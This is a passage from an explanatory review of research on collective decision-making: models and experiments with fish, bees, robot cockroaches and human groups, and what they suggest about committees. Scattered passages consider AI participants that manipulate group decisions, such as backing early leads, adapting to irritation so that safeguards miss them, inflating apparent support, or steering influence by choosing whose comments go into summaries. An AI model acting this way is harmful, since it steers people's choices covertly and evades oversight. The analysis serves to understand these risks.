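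In a model by Hartnett, Schertzer and colleagues (2016), *Heterogeneous Preference and Local Nonlinearity in Consensus Decision Making*, the effect of uninformed members depended on how members responded to their neighbours. Uninformed members reinforced the majority, even against a strongly biased minority, when the response was relatively linear. In more conformist groups, where the response was highly non-linear, they helped the strongly biased minority instead.

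This looks like the reverse of the argument for conformist copying, and the equations help to reconcile them. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of a member's neighbours who hold each option, and let k be the member's bias. In this model k = 1 means no preference, a larger k favours the + option, and a k below 1 favours the other. The member feels a social pull of

h = (kn₊ − n₋) / (kn₊ + n₋)

and next holds the + option with probability

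G = ½ [1 + tanh(bh) / tanh(b)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve, and b sets its steepness. If 55% of an uninformed member's neighbours are on the + side, then h = 0.1. As b approaches zero, the member's chance of adopting + approaches 55%, which is proportional copying. The chance is about 56.5% at b = 1 and 73% at b = 5, and it approaches 100% as b grows without limit. Copying the majority of three people corresponds to a b of about 1.3.

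Sevinchan, Sarkanych and colleagues (2024), in *Collective decision-making with heterogeneous biases*, describe b = 1 as almost linear, so a relatively linear response can still include some conformity. The three-person rule is close to the linear end of the scale. At exactly b = 0, in a large group where everyone sees everyone, uninformed members reproduce the split they see and do not affect the result, as under averaging. Hartnett and colleagues placed their members on a grid with only a few neighbours each, where local clusters might affect the result even at b = 0.

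Strong conformity probably helps the minority by making uninformed members commit early. The minority's stubborn members are slower to give way, so their view can at first be the more common one in many small neighbourhoods, even though they are fewer overall. An uninformed member with a very steep response adopts the locally leading view at once and passes it on, while one with a gentler response keeps changing its mind for longer, which gives the larger majority more time to influence it.

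This suggests that neutral members of a meeting help the majority most when they lean towards the prevailing view without rushing to join it. A neutral AI participant might not behave that way. An agent that backs whichever side is ahead after the first ten messages is responding very sharply to even a small lead, and it could lock in an early lead held by the most insistent people. The same agent might protect the majority if it waited until everyone had spoken.

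### One informed camp or two

In the 2005 model, uninformed members follow a small informed subset wherever it leads, which makes them look easy to steer. The 2011 models at first seem to contradict this, because in them uninformed members side with the larger faction against a determined minority.

Uninformed members follow the same rule whether the group has one informed camp or two, but they see different behavior around them. With one camp, its direction is the only lasting tendency they can pick up, even if only one member in 20 favors it. With two, each camp offsets part of the other's pull, which leaves the larger camp with a net advantage that conformist copying enlarges.

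Uninformed members therefore protect a majority only if the majority expresses its preference. If the six supporters of supplier A care so little that they say nothing, only B's supporters are arguing for a choice, and the neutral colleagues will follow them. Uninformed members would also offer no resistance to a single AI participant that argued for an option nobody else had considered, because there would be no larger camp for them to join.

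The protection also depends on how the minority exerts its influence. West and Bergstrom (2011), in *Can Ignorance Promote Democracy?*, a commentary on the 2011 paper, point out that its minorities are intransigent, meaning that they influence others only by refusing to change their minds. If a minority actively tried to persuade others, they write, uninformed members would make the group more vulnerable, as previously expected. A member with no view is the easiest to persuade. This matters a great deal for language models because, unlike fish, they can answer each neutral member separately and at length.

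All three 2011 models also include only two options. West and Bergstrom note that with three or more options, a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when no member's own preferences are circular. In that case, there is no clear majority for uninformed members to restore.

### Minorities that win anyway

Later models give a better idea of how strong a minority has to be before uninformed members can no longer help the majority. In *Consensus decision making on a complete graph*, Sarkanych, Sevinchan and colleagues (2024) analysed a version of the Hartnett model with random fluctuations, in which every member sees every other. In one case, 70% of the members had no preference and the informed members were divided 60 to 40. The larger camp had a bias of 1.5, and the smaller camp won once its bias passed about 1.8. A minority only moderately more strongly biased than the majority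 could therefore win in a group of mostly neutral members.

In the same study, when two weakly biased camps competed, a higher proportion of uninformed members reduced the winning side's lead at any given level of random fluctuation, which is relevant to the fading effect in the spatial model. Better connections between members can preserve some of that lead. In Sevinchan and colleagues' simulations of 10,000 members, well-connected groups kept a clear majority opinion at higher levels of fluctuation, and linking each member to about 1% of the others worked almost as well as linking everyone.

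*Decision making in heterogeneous self-propelled particle systems* (Estrada-Rodriguez, Villegas-Morral and Wolfram, 2025) models a group whose members both move and hold an opinion between −1 and +1. A minority of "leaders" has a strong pull towards +1, and a larger camp of "followers" has a weaker pull towards −1. Before adding movement, the researchers simulated opinions alone, with five leaders whose pull was ten times as strong as that of six followers. The group's average opinion settled at about 0.8, close to the leaders' preferred +1.

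The effect of ten uninformed members then depended on whether they could change their minds. When they averaged their opinions with everyone else's, the whole group moved to the leaders' side, much as in the averaging example with the suppliers. When they stayed at zero and influenced only the followers, the average fell to about 0.3. Estrada-Rodriguez and colleagues treat this as a move towards the majority's preference, but 0.3 is still on the leaders' side. These uninformed members also behave like people committed to neutrality, since they never move from zero.

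The model is also limited as a test of majority rule because it averages each camp's influence over the camp's size. In the simplest version, where everyone interacts, the final opinion depends on how determined the camps are and not on how many members they have, so a camp of six would have no more influence than an equally determined camp of two. In that version, uninformed members weaken the more determined camp, whether or not it is the smaller one.

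Estrada-Rodriguez and colleagues added movement to the model and set 20 leaders against 50 followers, with 20 uninformed members who stayed neutral. The group headed for the followers' target in about 43% of 200 runs and for the leaders' target in about 20%. It circled without going anywhere in about another 20% and took some other course in the rest. When the researchers made the leaders' pull five times stronger, the group never chose the followers' target, however many uninformed members they added. This is the same kind of limit as in the 2011 network model, where a sufficiently stubborn minority always wins.

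### When the group can compromise

A committee that is setting a budget or a date can settle between two positions, and models disagree about what uninformed members do then.

Pinkoviezky, Couzin and Gov (2018), in *Collective conflict resolution in groups on the move*, simulated flocks with two informed camps, each with five members, that preferred directions about 149° apart. With ten uninformed members, the camps nearly cancelled each other out, and the flock kept changing direction. With 80, it followed one camp's direction for long stretches. The researchers attribute this to the winning camp moving to the front and the losing camp to the back. A larger uninformed population kept the camps further apart, so the losers had few opponents nearby to influence. When one camp was larger, the flock tended to follow it, although there was a trade-off between deciding quickly and reliably choosing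 the majority's direction.

*Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which uninformed members have nearly the opposite effect, helping a group hold on to a compromise. The group has two close-knit halves joined by only a few links, and the leaders in each half prefer a different direction. Uninformed members favour neither direction, but they resist rapid turning.

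When the leaders' directions are close together, the group settles on a stable compromise. As the directions move apart, the strain on the few links between the halves grows. At a certain angle the compromise disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation, and the halves can then settle near their own leaders' targets. Adding uninformed members slows the split but does not change this angle. When the conflict is growing steadily, the group therefore still appears to agree for some time after the stable compromise has disappeared. The extra angle reached during this delay grows as the two-thirds power of the resistance to turning, so doubling the resistance increases it by about 59%.

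The two models probably differ because only one lets members change whom they interact with. Pinkoviezky and colleagues let members move and change neighbours, so a losing camp can become isolated. Colombo and colleagues keep the links fixed, so uninformed members can delay a change but cannot rearrange the group. A committee around a table is closer to the fixed network, while an online forum where people choose which threads to read is closer to the moving flock. In such a committee, a compromise that survives a long meeting would be weak evidence that the two sides' views have moved closer.

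### Minorities that are right

Couzin and colleagues warn that uninformed members hold back any determined minority, however good its case. The models' results do not depend on why a member holds its preference firmly.

Suppose the five who want supplier B hold out because they have seen A's delivery records, while the six who prefer A have only read its brochure. On their own, the eleven might well choose B, and the firm would be better off. If ten colleagues with no view joined and copied the more common opinion, they could bring the group back to A. In the models, this would count as a return to majority control, whether the five held out because of the delivery records or because they were friends of B's sales representative.

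Whether adding uninformed members improves a decision therefore depends on why some members feel strongly. If all members are about equally reliable, Condorcet's theorem favours the majority, and restoring its control usually makes the decision better. If strong feeling tends to come from knowledge, the plain averaging model has an advantage because it gives more weight to members with firmer views, and adding uninformed members doesn't remove that weight. Committees rarely know in advance which case applies. They can ask the five for their reasons, and neutral colleagues who listen to the answer are then no longer uninformed in the models' sense.

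## Experiments with fish, insects and robots

In the models, uninformed members help a majority against a stubborn minority. Couzin and colleagues tested this prediction on golden shiners, small freshwater fish that school strongly. Couzin points out in Live Science's *Democracy May Depend on the Ignorant* that schooling fish suit this test because their movements show where they are trying to go.

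### Six fish for blue, five for yellow

The researchers taught some shiners to swim from a starting point to a blue target and others to swim to a yellow one. Shiners are naturally drawn to yellow, so the yellow-trained fish had the stronger preference without extra training. Each school contained six blue-trained fish, five yellow-trained fish and zero, five or ten untrained fish. The team also ran a control with the colours reversed, so that the majority of six had the stronger preference. Each condition had 18 trials.

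| Untrained fish | Blue majority wins (weaker preference) | Yellow majority wins (stronger preference) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 20% | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| 5 | about 50% | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| 10 | over 60% | 11 of 18 (61%) |

The percentages for the blue majority come from Live Science. The rise is statistically significant (P = 0.018). If untrained fish made no difference, a trend at least this strong would appear in about 2% of such experiments. In the control, the majority won 72% of all trials, and the number of untrained fish had no detectable effect (P = 0.71).

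The control helps to rule out two other explanations. If untrained fish drew schools towards blue, the yellow majority should have lost more often as more untrained fish were added, but there was no such trend. Untrained fish might also have made the outcome more random, which would raise the blue majority's success rate from 20% to 50% without any real support for it. The control counts against this too, because the yellow majority did better with five untrained fish than with none. But a result just over 60% in 18 trials is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the experiment gives better evidence that the minority lost control than that the majority gained it.

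The untrained fish presumably shared the inborn liking for yellow, yet adding them helped the fish trained to blue, which strengthens the result. But the liking also limits the experiment. The fish trained to yellow had the stronger preference in every trial, and the researchers could not set its strength as they had in the models. The trials therefore do not show how stubborn a minority must be to win regardless of how many untrained fish join.

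The researchers had not planned to use the bias. *Behind the scenes* (Grobis, 2015) reports that Christos Ioannou, who ran the trials, discovered it by surprise, and that he and Couzin considered throwing the data out. Ioannou recalls a delay between running the experiments and realising that the model predicted an effect of untrained fish only when one preference was stronger. A P value is less convincing when researchers recognise the prediction after collecting the data. Agreement with three different models partly offsets this weakness, but a repeat with a prediction written down in advance would be stronger evidence.

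### Informed fish and scout bees

The evidence that a few informed animals can lead others who have no preference is older and simpler. *Influence of body size on leadership in shoals of golden shiners* (Reebs, 2001) describes an experiment published in 2000 in which a shoal of 12 shiners learned to expect food around midday in one corner of a large tank. Reebs then replaced most of them with newcomers, leaving one, three or five experienced fish. The newcomers followed the experienced fish to the food corner, whereas a shoal of only newcomers would have stayed in the shaded end of the tank all day. Three experienced fish out of 12 was the smallest number that led the others consistently.

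Reebs next varied the size of the fish. Three large experienced fish brought nine small newcomers along in all five trials. Three small experienced fish brought nine large newcomers along in two of six trials. In three others, the small fish went to the food corner by themselves, and in the last, the whole shoal stayed in the shade. Reebs suggests that the large fish were more wary and less eager to feed.

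Guppies prefer to follow large leaders whatever their own size, according to *Guppies Prefer to Follow Large (Robot) Leaders Irrespective of Own Size*. Followers in the movement models respond to all their neighbours in the same way, but real fish evidently do not. Whether knowledge moves a group can therefore depend on which member has it.

Honeybee swarms are guided by a smaller informed share, the roughly 5% of bees that are scouts. Beekman, Fathke and Seeley (2006), in *How does an informed minority of scouts guide a honeybee swarm*, explain that the other bees pay no attention while the scouts choose a nest site, yet the swarm flies directly there, often over several kilometres. Bee Culture's *Flight Guidance Mechanisms Of Honey Bee Swarms* gives a slightly lower informed share, 3% to 4%.

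Beekman and colleagues tested whether scouts guide the others by scent or by sight. They painted over the scent gland of every bee in three swarms of about 4,000, and painted a different part of the body in three comparison swarms. The swarms with sealed glands still flew directly to a new nest site. The researchers also found that some bees streaked through the swarm much faster than the rest, and *Scouts behave as streakers in honeybee swarms* later identified these as scouts.

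This makes bees a less exact match for the 2005 movement model than one might think from the 5% figure. Schultz (2008) describes a rival "subtle guide" hypothesis, in which scouts give no conspicuous signal and just tend to fly towards the new home, as informed members do in the model. Streaking is conspicuous, so it probably helps the other bees tell which ones to follow.

The scouts also normally agree before the swarm takes off. *Moving without a purpose* cites two studies of swarms that left while their scouts were still split and could not guide themselves once in the air. In one case, the scouts had reached a quorum for two sites at the same time. Such a swarm has two informed camps and thousands of uninformed bees, but no majority control like that in the 2011 models emerged. The models mostly assume that the group stays together and reaches one of the two targets, but a real group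 can fail to reach either.

### Robots among cockroaches

The closest animal parallel to an AI participant is a machine that animals treat as one of their own. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) put such machines among American cockroaches that were choosing where to rest. Halloy told Scientific American that cockroaches suited the test better than ants or bees because their social structures are simpler (*Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds*).

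Each trial lasted three hours in a round arena one metre across, with two shelters made of red plastic film. Cockroaches prefer the dark and stay longer where others are resting. A cockroach alone under a lightly shaded shelter had a 6.6% chance of leaving in any given second, but when six were there, each had a 0.3% chance. A shelter with a small early lead therefore tends to keep its occupants and gain more, so most of the group can end up in one shelter without any insect having compared the two.

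Some groups consisted of 16 cockroaches, and others of 12 cockroaches and four small wheeled robots. The researchers wrapped the robots, which did not look like cockroaches, in paper carrying cockroach scent. Two cockroaches that met outside the shelters stayed in contact for about 9.5 seconds on average. A cockroach stayed about 7.5 seconds with a scented robot and only 2.5 with an unscented one. The robots could also detect the insects and, like them, rested longer when others were nearby.

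In the first set of trials, the robots preferred the dark, as cockroaches do, and both shelters were equally dark. Mixed groups settled on one shelter in 28 of 30 trials, compared with 20 of 30 for groups of cockroaches alone. Halloy and colleagues emphasise that the two kinds of group behaved alike, but the robots seem to have made agreement more common, even though they had no preference between the shelters.

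The researchers then made one shelter lighter and programmed the robots to prefer it. Cockroaches alone settled on a shelter in 22 of 30 trials and chose the light one in 27% of those. Mixed groups settled about as often and chose the light one in 61% of those cases. In the other 39%, the insects drew the robots into the dark shelter.

The robots, which made up a quarter of each mixed group, raised the light shelter's share of decisions by 34 percentage points compared with groups without robots. This shows that they steered decisions across the trials as a whole. It does not show that they decided any particular trial, because cockroaches sometimes chose the light shelter by themselves.

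Besides preferring light, the robots found shelters faster than the cockroaches and had a stronger preference for one shelter over the other. On average, a robot found an empty shelter in less than two minutes, while a cockroach took about six. Cockroaches left the dark shelter about a quarter less readily than the light one, while the robots left the light shelter about 60% less readily than the dark one. The four robots were therefore a minority with a strong preference that also tended to arrive first. The experiment cannot separate the effects of preference and speed, and an AI agent in a meeting may well have both advantages.

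Halloy and colleagues argue that the robots shared in the decision and did not merely act as bait. The trials in which the insects' preference prevailed support this, because the robots changed their choice, which bait cannot do. But bait can also be effective. In a separate test with two shelters, at least 80% of the cockroaches gathered under the shelter with a motionless scented robot in more than 66% of trials. Experiments with fish have tested more directly whether a machine gains influence by responding to the animals.

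### What makes fish follow a robot

Maxeiner, Hocke and colleagues (2023), in *Social competence improves the performance of biomimetic robots leading live fish*, tested whether a robot leads better when it reacts to being avoided. Their robot is a 3D-printed guppy moved by a magnet under the tank. It approaches a live guppy, and once the guppy has stayed close for two seconds, the robot swims ahead along the walls. If the guppy falls behind, the robot goes back and approaches again.

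A camera tracks the guppy, and software continually updates a score from 0 to 1 for how much the fish has been moving away. When the score is 0, the robot heads straight for the fish at up to 30 centimetres a second, and when it is 1, the robot approaches from the side at 8 centimetres a second. The researchers compared this robot with one that always approached in the same moderately careful way. In a second experiment, they compared it with one that varied its approach randomly over a similar range, regardless of what the fish did.

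The responsive robot was the better leader. It needed fewer approaches, and the guppies followed it for longer at a time. Variety itself also seemed to attract the fish, so the random robot was a useful comparison. But each trial involved a single guppy, so the experiments measured whether one fish would follow, not what a group would decide.

The models' rules can reproduce how a school moves, but they were not enough to make live fish accept the robot. Science of Intelligence, the Berlin research cluster involved in the work, reports that the team tried several published sets of rules, including Couzin's, and that none produced a real connection with the fish. The connection came when the researchers made the robot return to the fish whenever it became isolated.

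*Swimming with robots*, a review by Ijspeert, Mondada and colleagues (2026), describes similar results in other species. A zebrafish shoal more readily accepted a robot that alternated between leading and following than one that always tried to lead. This fits the simulations in which leaders who ignored the others eventually split the group. Golden shiners and guppies more readily accept robots with realistic eyes and natural movements. For weakly electric fish, the right electrical signals are enough to recruit followers and can override the effect of how the robot moves. Each species seems to rely on its own cues to accept group members, and a robot that reproduces those cues can be quite unlike the animal in other respects. For people who meet only through text, fluent writing might be the main cue for accepting someone as a member of the group.

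Robots that persist in one direction can lead a group in some settings. In *Social Integrating Robots Suggest Mitigation Strategies for Ecosystem Decay*, three robots swam constantly in one direction around a circular corridor with three zebrafish, and the fish tended to swim with them. Groups of six zebrafish without robots favoured neither direction. Persistence may have been enough to lead the fish because the robots made up half the group and the corridor allowed only two directions.

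Evidence on responsive machines is still limited. Ijspeert and colleagues counted 103 papers on interactions between robots and fish, and only 31% used robots that adjust to the fish in real time. If the guppy result extends to people, an AI agent that detects irritation and softens its approach could have more influence than one that keeps repeating its argument. A safeguard designed to detect only stubborn agents would then miss the responsive one.

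### From shoals to committees

Animal experiments are good at establishing cause because researchers can add, remove or reprogram a member and then repeat the trial with fresh animals, which a human committee would not allow. Researchers can also isolate a mechanism, as Beekman and colleagues did by sealing honeybees' scent glands. Together, these experiments show that a few members can steer a group whose other members don't understand that they are being steered.

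These experiments provide little evidence about reputation. Halloy's team and Maxeiner's tested each animal only once, so no cockroach or guppy had a chance to learn that a robot had led it badly. Fish do learn about robots they meet repeatedly, and Ijspeert and colleagues report that guppies come to anticipate a robot's movements. But anticipating a robot's movements is very different from remembering that it has repeatedly led them badly.

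The only deception in these experiments was disguise. The scented robots passed as cockroaches but could not make a false claim about a shelter. Carl Bergstrom, who co-wrote the commentary on the shiner study, told Live Science that the opinionated individuals in the study's models could not lie about an option either. An AI agent can lie, though the people it talks to can ask for its evidence.

These experiments involve almost no argument. The closest thing to it occurs among honeybees before a swarm takes off. A scout that has found a good cavity reports its location by dancing. Other scouts read the dance but inspect the cavity themselves before dancing for it, so support for a site rests on many separate visits.

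## Experiments with human groups without AI

To compare people with fish, researchers have to keep the people from talking, so several teams asked volunteers to choose in silence where to walk. Other teams let people see each other's choices in naming games and votes, also without discussion. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how people respond to each other's choices than about how they respond to arguments.

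### Walking to a target in silence

*Consensus decision making in human crowds* (Dyer, Ioannou and colleagues, 2008) tested 40 groups of eight people, drawn from students, open-day visitors and schoolchildren. Each group started in the middle of a circle ten metres across, with the numbers 1 to 16 spaced around its edge and everyone facing a random direction. The researchers told them to walk at a normal speed, stay together and not talk or gesture. Each person also received a slip of paper to memorise and keep hidden from the others. Some slips gave a number to head for without leaving the group, and the rest had only the instruction to stay with it.

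In 20 of the groups, the researchers gave a target to zero, one or two people. One informed person out of eight was enough to make the group finish much closer to the target, and adding a second did not significantly improve accuracy. Groups with two informed people reached the edge faster than groups with none, which spent a lot of time walking in circles.

Informed people spent more time at the front once the group was walking in one direction, as informed members do in the 2005 movement model. Unlike the simulated leaders, they also gave small cues by glancing over their shoulders, walking backwards facing the others or pacing along the group's edge. The rule against talking and gesturing did not remove all communication, so the experiment is better evidence for the model's prediction than for its mechanism.

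The other 20 groups contained two informed camps with targets on opposite sides of the circle. When three people had one target and two had the other, the three won in 15 of 20 groups. A camp of four beat a camp of two in ten of 12 groups. A camp of three beat a single person in nine of 12 groups and lost in one, and the other two groups finished near neither target. The conflict did not measurably slow the groups down, although three groups split up and had to start again.

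Dyer and colleagues conclude that groups nearly always followed the majority, but a minority of two beat a majority of three a quarter of the time. When the minority won, it led the group exactly to its target in a median of nine seconds, compared with 11 seconds when the majority led. An observer could not have told from the speed or accuracy of the walk that the minority was leading. In contests of two against two, the pair that started closer together tended to win, so a chance advantage in position can also decide which pair wins.

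Both camps had the same instruction, so neither had a reason to be more stubborn than the other. With the camps equally determined, the larger one usually won. The experiment did not test whether a determined minority can beat a half-hearted majority.

### Larger crowds and more uninformed people

In *Leadership, consensus decision making and collective behaviour in humans*, Dyer, Johansson and colleagues (2009) varied whether groups included uninformed people. Small groups again chose between two opposite directions. Group size and the presence of uninformed members both affected how quickly a group decided and how likely it was to split. According to *Best-of-n decision making by human groups*, experiments on moving crowds and on animals found that groups reached consensus more often when some members started without an opinion.

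This supports part of the fish result. Uninformed people seem to help a group stay together, but the group can follow either its minority or its majority.

The same paper describes crowds of 100 and 200 people, and Wu and Sun (2014) give the figures for the crowd of 200 in *Computer Simulation of Leadership, Consensus Decision Making and Collective Behaviour in Humans*. With five informed people, 5% of the crowd arrived at the target. With ten, 89% arrived after 250 seconds, and with 20, everyone arrived in 75 seconds. Between 5% and 10% of a large crowd may therefore be enough to lead it, compared with one person in eight in the small groups. The 2005 model also predicts that larger groups need a smaller informed proportion.

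Only one crowd of 200 took part, however, and the original researchers called the result anecdotal. Wu and Sun simulated the large-crowd experiment 100 times per setting, and the simulated crowd also became highly accurate once more than about 10% of its members were informed. But their simulated walkers follow rules of attraction and alignment much like those in Couzin's model, so the agreement is little evidence that real people follow such rules.

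Where the informed people start also affects how quickly they lead the group. In groups of ten, two informed people took a median of about 14 seconds when one started in the centre and the other at the edge, compared with 21 when both started in the centre. The researchers suggest that someone in the centre has less room to move and takes longer to find the target, while someone at the edge can line up with it easily. In Wu and Sun's simulation, two informed people in the centre had the advantage, probably because they knew where the target was from the start.

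### Finding the largest of four sites

The walkers with no target could not judge whether they were going to the right place, but in *Best-of-n decision making by human groups*, everyone had some evidence of their own. Groups of seven to ten students steered identical toy bulldozers around a virtual field and had 100 seconds to gather on the largest of four circular sites. They could see each other move but could not otherwise communicate. Everyone earned a reward if the whole group gathered on the largest site, and a larger reward if it did so quickly.

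In some trials, two of the players saw a yellow arrow above the correct site. The others did not know who had seen it, or whether anyone had. Groups with two informed players succeeded in 98% of trials and never settled on a wrong site. Groups did worse when the sites were close in size if they had no informed players, but this did not affect the success rate of groups that had two.

The informed players moved away from the group more readily and were more likely to head straight for a site without waiting for a majority. Some also persuaded others without words. One left the correct site, drove up to a majority that had gathered on a wrong one, and drove back, and the others gradually followed. The researchers suggest that this appeals to a sense of reciprocity, because the player had come to the group first. The tactic can backfire if the others think the player has changed sides.

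The 98% figure comes from conditions that favour an informed minority. All the players wanted the same outcome, the minority was right, and the others could inspect the sites themselves. Even with informed players present, groups took longer when the sites were harder to tell apart, which suggests that the others did not follow blindly. The researchers warn that the results might have been very different for a choice based on taste. A committee choosing between suppliers usually has to consider both matters of fact and matters of taste.

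The longer players had been at a site, the less likely they also were to leave it, although a large majority at another site weakened this reluctance. A member who gets others to settle early could benefit from their reluctance to move, as the robots that reached shelters before the cockroaches may have. An AI agent that offers the first complete proposal in a meeting might gain a similar advantage.

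*Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller experiment on groups whose members differed in confidence but had no special information. Groups of two to four people briefly saw four blurred patterns, one of which had a different orientation. Each person privately recorded an answer and their confidence in it. The group then decided by moving their fingers across a touchscreen to one of four targets, while cardboard screens hid everything except their arms.

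The more confident a person was, the more likely the group was to choose that person's answer. Groups were also more likely to choose an answer if it was correct. Confidence mattered less in larger groups, especially when the confident person was wrong. If that trend continued, one overconfident member would have little effect on a committee of eleven, but the experiment can't establish this because its groups had at most four people. Interaction made groups more accurate than their average member but, on the whole, less accurate than their best member, whom only 11 of the 44 groups beat.

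### Overturning an established convention

People who already share a convention lose something whenever they fail to match the others, unlike the uninformed walkers, who had nothing to lose by following. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many committed people it takes to replace an established convention.

Researchers recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random, and both partners chose a name for a picture of a face without seeing the other's choice. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. No one could see the group's overall choices, yet each group settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates, who always used the same alternative name and made up about 15% to 35% of a group.

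The attempts failed when the committed minority was below 25% of the group. At 25% or more, they succeeded, and most or all of the others adopted the new name. In one case, the difference between failure and success was a single confederate. A large enough minority could still replace the old name when the payment for matching was doubled or tripled.

This threshold is well above the 10% that the naming game predicts. One likely reason is that people remember more than their last exchange. Suppose a member remembers the last 12 partners and switches only if at least seven of them used the new name. If 15% of the group are committed to the new name and nobody else uses it, the chance of meeting seven or more of them in 12 rounds is about one in 1,500. At 25%, it is about one in 70. Each convert makes others more likely to encounter the new name, so at 25% a few early converts can soon produce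 more, while at 15% even the first converts take a very long time to appear.

The experiment is good evidence that human groups can have a tipping point, but the 25% figure is specific to this game. Ten groups are too few to locate the threshold precisely, especially when one person is 5% of a group of 20. People who remembered more or cared about the old name would presumably be harder to convert.

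A quarter of the group, or about three people in a committee of eleven, may not be a useful safety limit for AI participants, because committee members hear everyone at once and can take a show of hands. In Centola's game, a count would have shown early on that about three quarters of the group still preferred the old name.

### Deciding who sees whose vote

In Centola's game, anyone could meet anyone, but in most organisations people hear regularly from only some of their colleagues. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues showed in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019) that who hears from whom can decide a vote, even when the two sides are the same size and every voter reaches the same number of others.

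In one experiment, 24 people played a voting game in two parties of 12. Before the final vote, each player could see how some of the others intended to vote and could change their own intention. A party needed at least 60% of the votes to win. Players earned most if their own party won, less if the other party won, and nothing if neither did. Players who thought their party was losing therefore had a reason to switch their vote.

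Suppose ten people are evenly split between suppliers A and B, and each hears from four others. Every supporter of A hears from two people on each side and, counting their own view, sees A ahead by three to two. Three of B's supporters hear from three supporters of A and one of B, so they also see A ahead by three to two. The remaining two supporters of B hear almost entirely from their own side. Eight of the ten think A is winning, even though each person's view reaches exactly four others.

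Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party wastes its votes. B's supporters waste much of their influence on two people who already agree with them. A few "zealots" who never change their vote can produce the same bias if they are at the right points in the network. The experiments, with 2,520 people, confirmed the predicted effects. The zealots were simple bots that displayed a fixed vote, so they needed no arguments or language skills.

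The players had a strong incentive to avoid deadlock, and a committee that can postpone its decision may be harder to influence. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI tool could influence a decision without expressing a view. If it chooses which colleagues' comments to put in each person's summary, it controls who hears from whom. Counting the AI participants in a group would not reveal this kind of influence.

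### Showing people which answer is popular

Stewart's players saw part of the group's opinion. *The dark side of the vote* (Morton, Piovesan and Tyran, 2019) tested whether accurate information about what many others had chosen improved people's decisions. The effect depended on whether most people were right to begin with.

The researchers had students at the University of Copenhagen answer 30 quiz questions, each with two possible answers, in anonymous groups of five. The majority's answer became the group's answer, and every member earned money if it was correct. Some questions were easy, some were hard, and others were misleading, meaning that most people tend to get them wrong because of a common reasoning error. The researchers call voters biased on a question if they are more likely to choose the wrong answer than the right one.

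If each of five voters independently has a probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms cover five, four and three correct votes. Their sum is about 91% at p = 0.76, the share of individuals who were right on the easy questions, and about 25% at p = 0.36, the share on the misleading ones. Voting amplifies the voters' existing tendency, so when most of them are biased, Condorcet's theorem reverses and a majority is right less often than an individual. The groups came close to these predictions, with 87% correct on the easy questions and 28% on the misleading ones.

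In other sessions, the students chose an answer, saw what percentage of earlier participants had picked each option, and could then confirm their choice or switch. In separate sessions, they saw what percentage of earlier participants had been right, but not which answer those participants had chosen.

| Questions | Individuals, no information | Groups, no information | Groups shown the popular answer | Groups shown the success rate |
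|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76% correct | 87% | 97% | 90% |
| Hard | 50% correct | 53% | 41% | 50% |
| Misleading | 36% correct | 28% | 8% | 29% |

Showing people the popular answer helped when only a minority was biased, but did serious harm when the majority was biased. On the misleading questions, the share of individuals voting correctly fell from 36% to 20%. Many people who would have voted correctly gave up their answer because they saw it was unpopular. The share also fell on the hard questions, but that drop was not statistically significant.

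Showing voters the success rate of earlier participants barely changed the groups' results, though individual voters improved slightly once Morton and colleagues allowed for differences between questions and people. The success rate should have helped on misleading questions, because someone who learns that most earlier participants got a two-option question wrong can infer that their own first answer is probably wrong too, and switch. Overconfidence may be part of the reason it didn't help more. In a session without voting, only one of 25 participants thought they had been wrong more often than right, when four had been. People may have thought a low success rate applied to others and not to them.

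Much like uninformed members in the models, these voters moved towards the more common option, even though they had an answer of their own and nobody was pressing them to agree. The researchers showed them true popularity figures, but a participant who could inflate the apparent support for an option could presumably exploit the same response.

### Whether uninformed people protect a majority

In the trials by Couzin and colleagues, untrained fish weakened a stubborn minority's control over the school. None of the human experiments above repeats that test. In the 2008 walking experiment, the minority and majority were equally determined, and the number of uninformed people changed only because the camps changed size. The 2009 experiment measured speed and splitting. Centola's groups contained a committed minority but no neutral members, and all of Stewart's players belonged to a party. A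 direct test would vary the number of neutral people in groups where the minority cares more about the result than the majority does.

The copying on which the effect depends is better supported. In experiments where people had to reach consensus over a communication network, those without a preference tended to choose what most of their neighbours had chosen, though they were somewhat reluctant to change their previous choice. People with a preference held on to it but gave way under heavy peer or time pressure. These habits roughly match the assumptions in the 2011 models.

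In *In the Dark*, Werntz and Oppenheimer (2022) simulated human groups using a psychological theory of how people weigh evidence. Each group had two equally determined camps. With camps of six, adding six uninformed members raised the chance of consensus within the time limit from 72% to 79%, although adding only one or two slowed the group down. With camps of 20, adding 20 uninformed members raised the chance of consensus by only about three percentage points. Because the camps were equal, the simulation cannot show whether uninformed members favour a majority. Werntz and Oppenheimer also point out that people feel less pull towards the group than fish do.

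A more basic objection to applying the fish result to people is that people argue. Discussion can lead a group to a correct answer that only a minority, or nobody, believed at the start, so the initial split need not determine the outcome. A minority could also win over the neutral members, as West and Bergstrom warned. But when a committee settles an item through nods and silence, a neutral member has little information except how much support each option appears to have, and the Copenhagen voters shifted a long way on that information alone. The protective effect is therefore most plausible for items that get little discussion, and weakest where one side argues at length.

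People also often know who the expert is, but the researchers kept the walkers and the bulldozer drivers from knowing who was informed. In a committee, neutral colleagues might side with two engineers against six people who have never used the product. But people judge expertise partly by confidence, and Coucke and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people struggle to match the confidence they express to the quality of their evidence. A determined minority can therefore pass for experts, and neutral members who defer to expertise would then strengthen it.

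People can abstain, unlike fish in a school, which have to swim somewhere. The effect of abstaining depends on how the group decides. If the supplier committee votes and its neutral members abstain, the majority still wins six to five and needs no protection from the minority. If the committee talks until nobody objects, neutral members who stay silent do nothing to show that the majority is larger, so the five can wear down the six as before.

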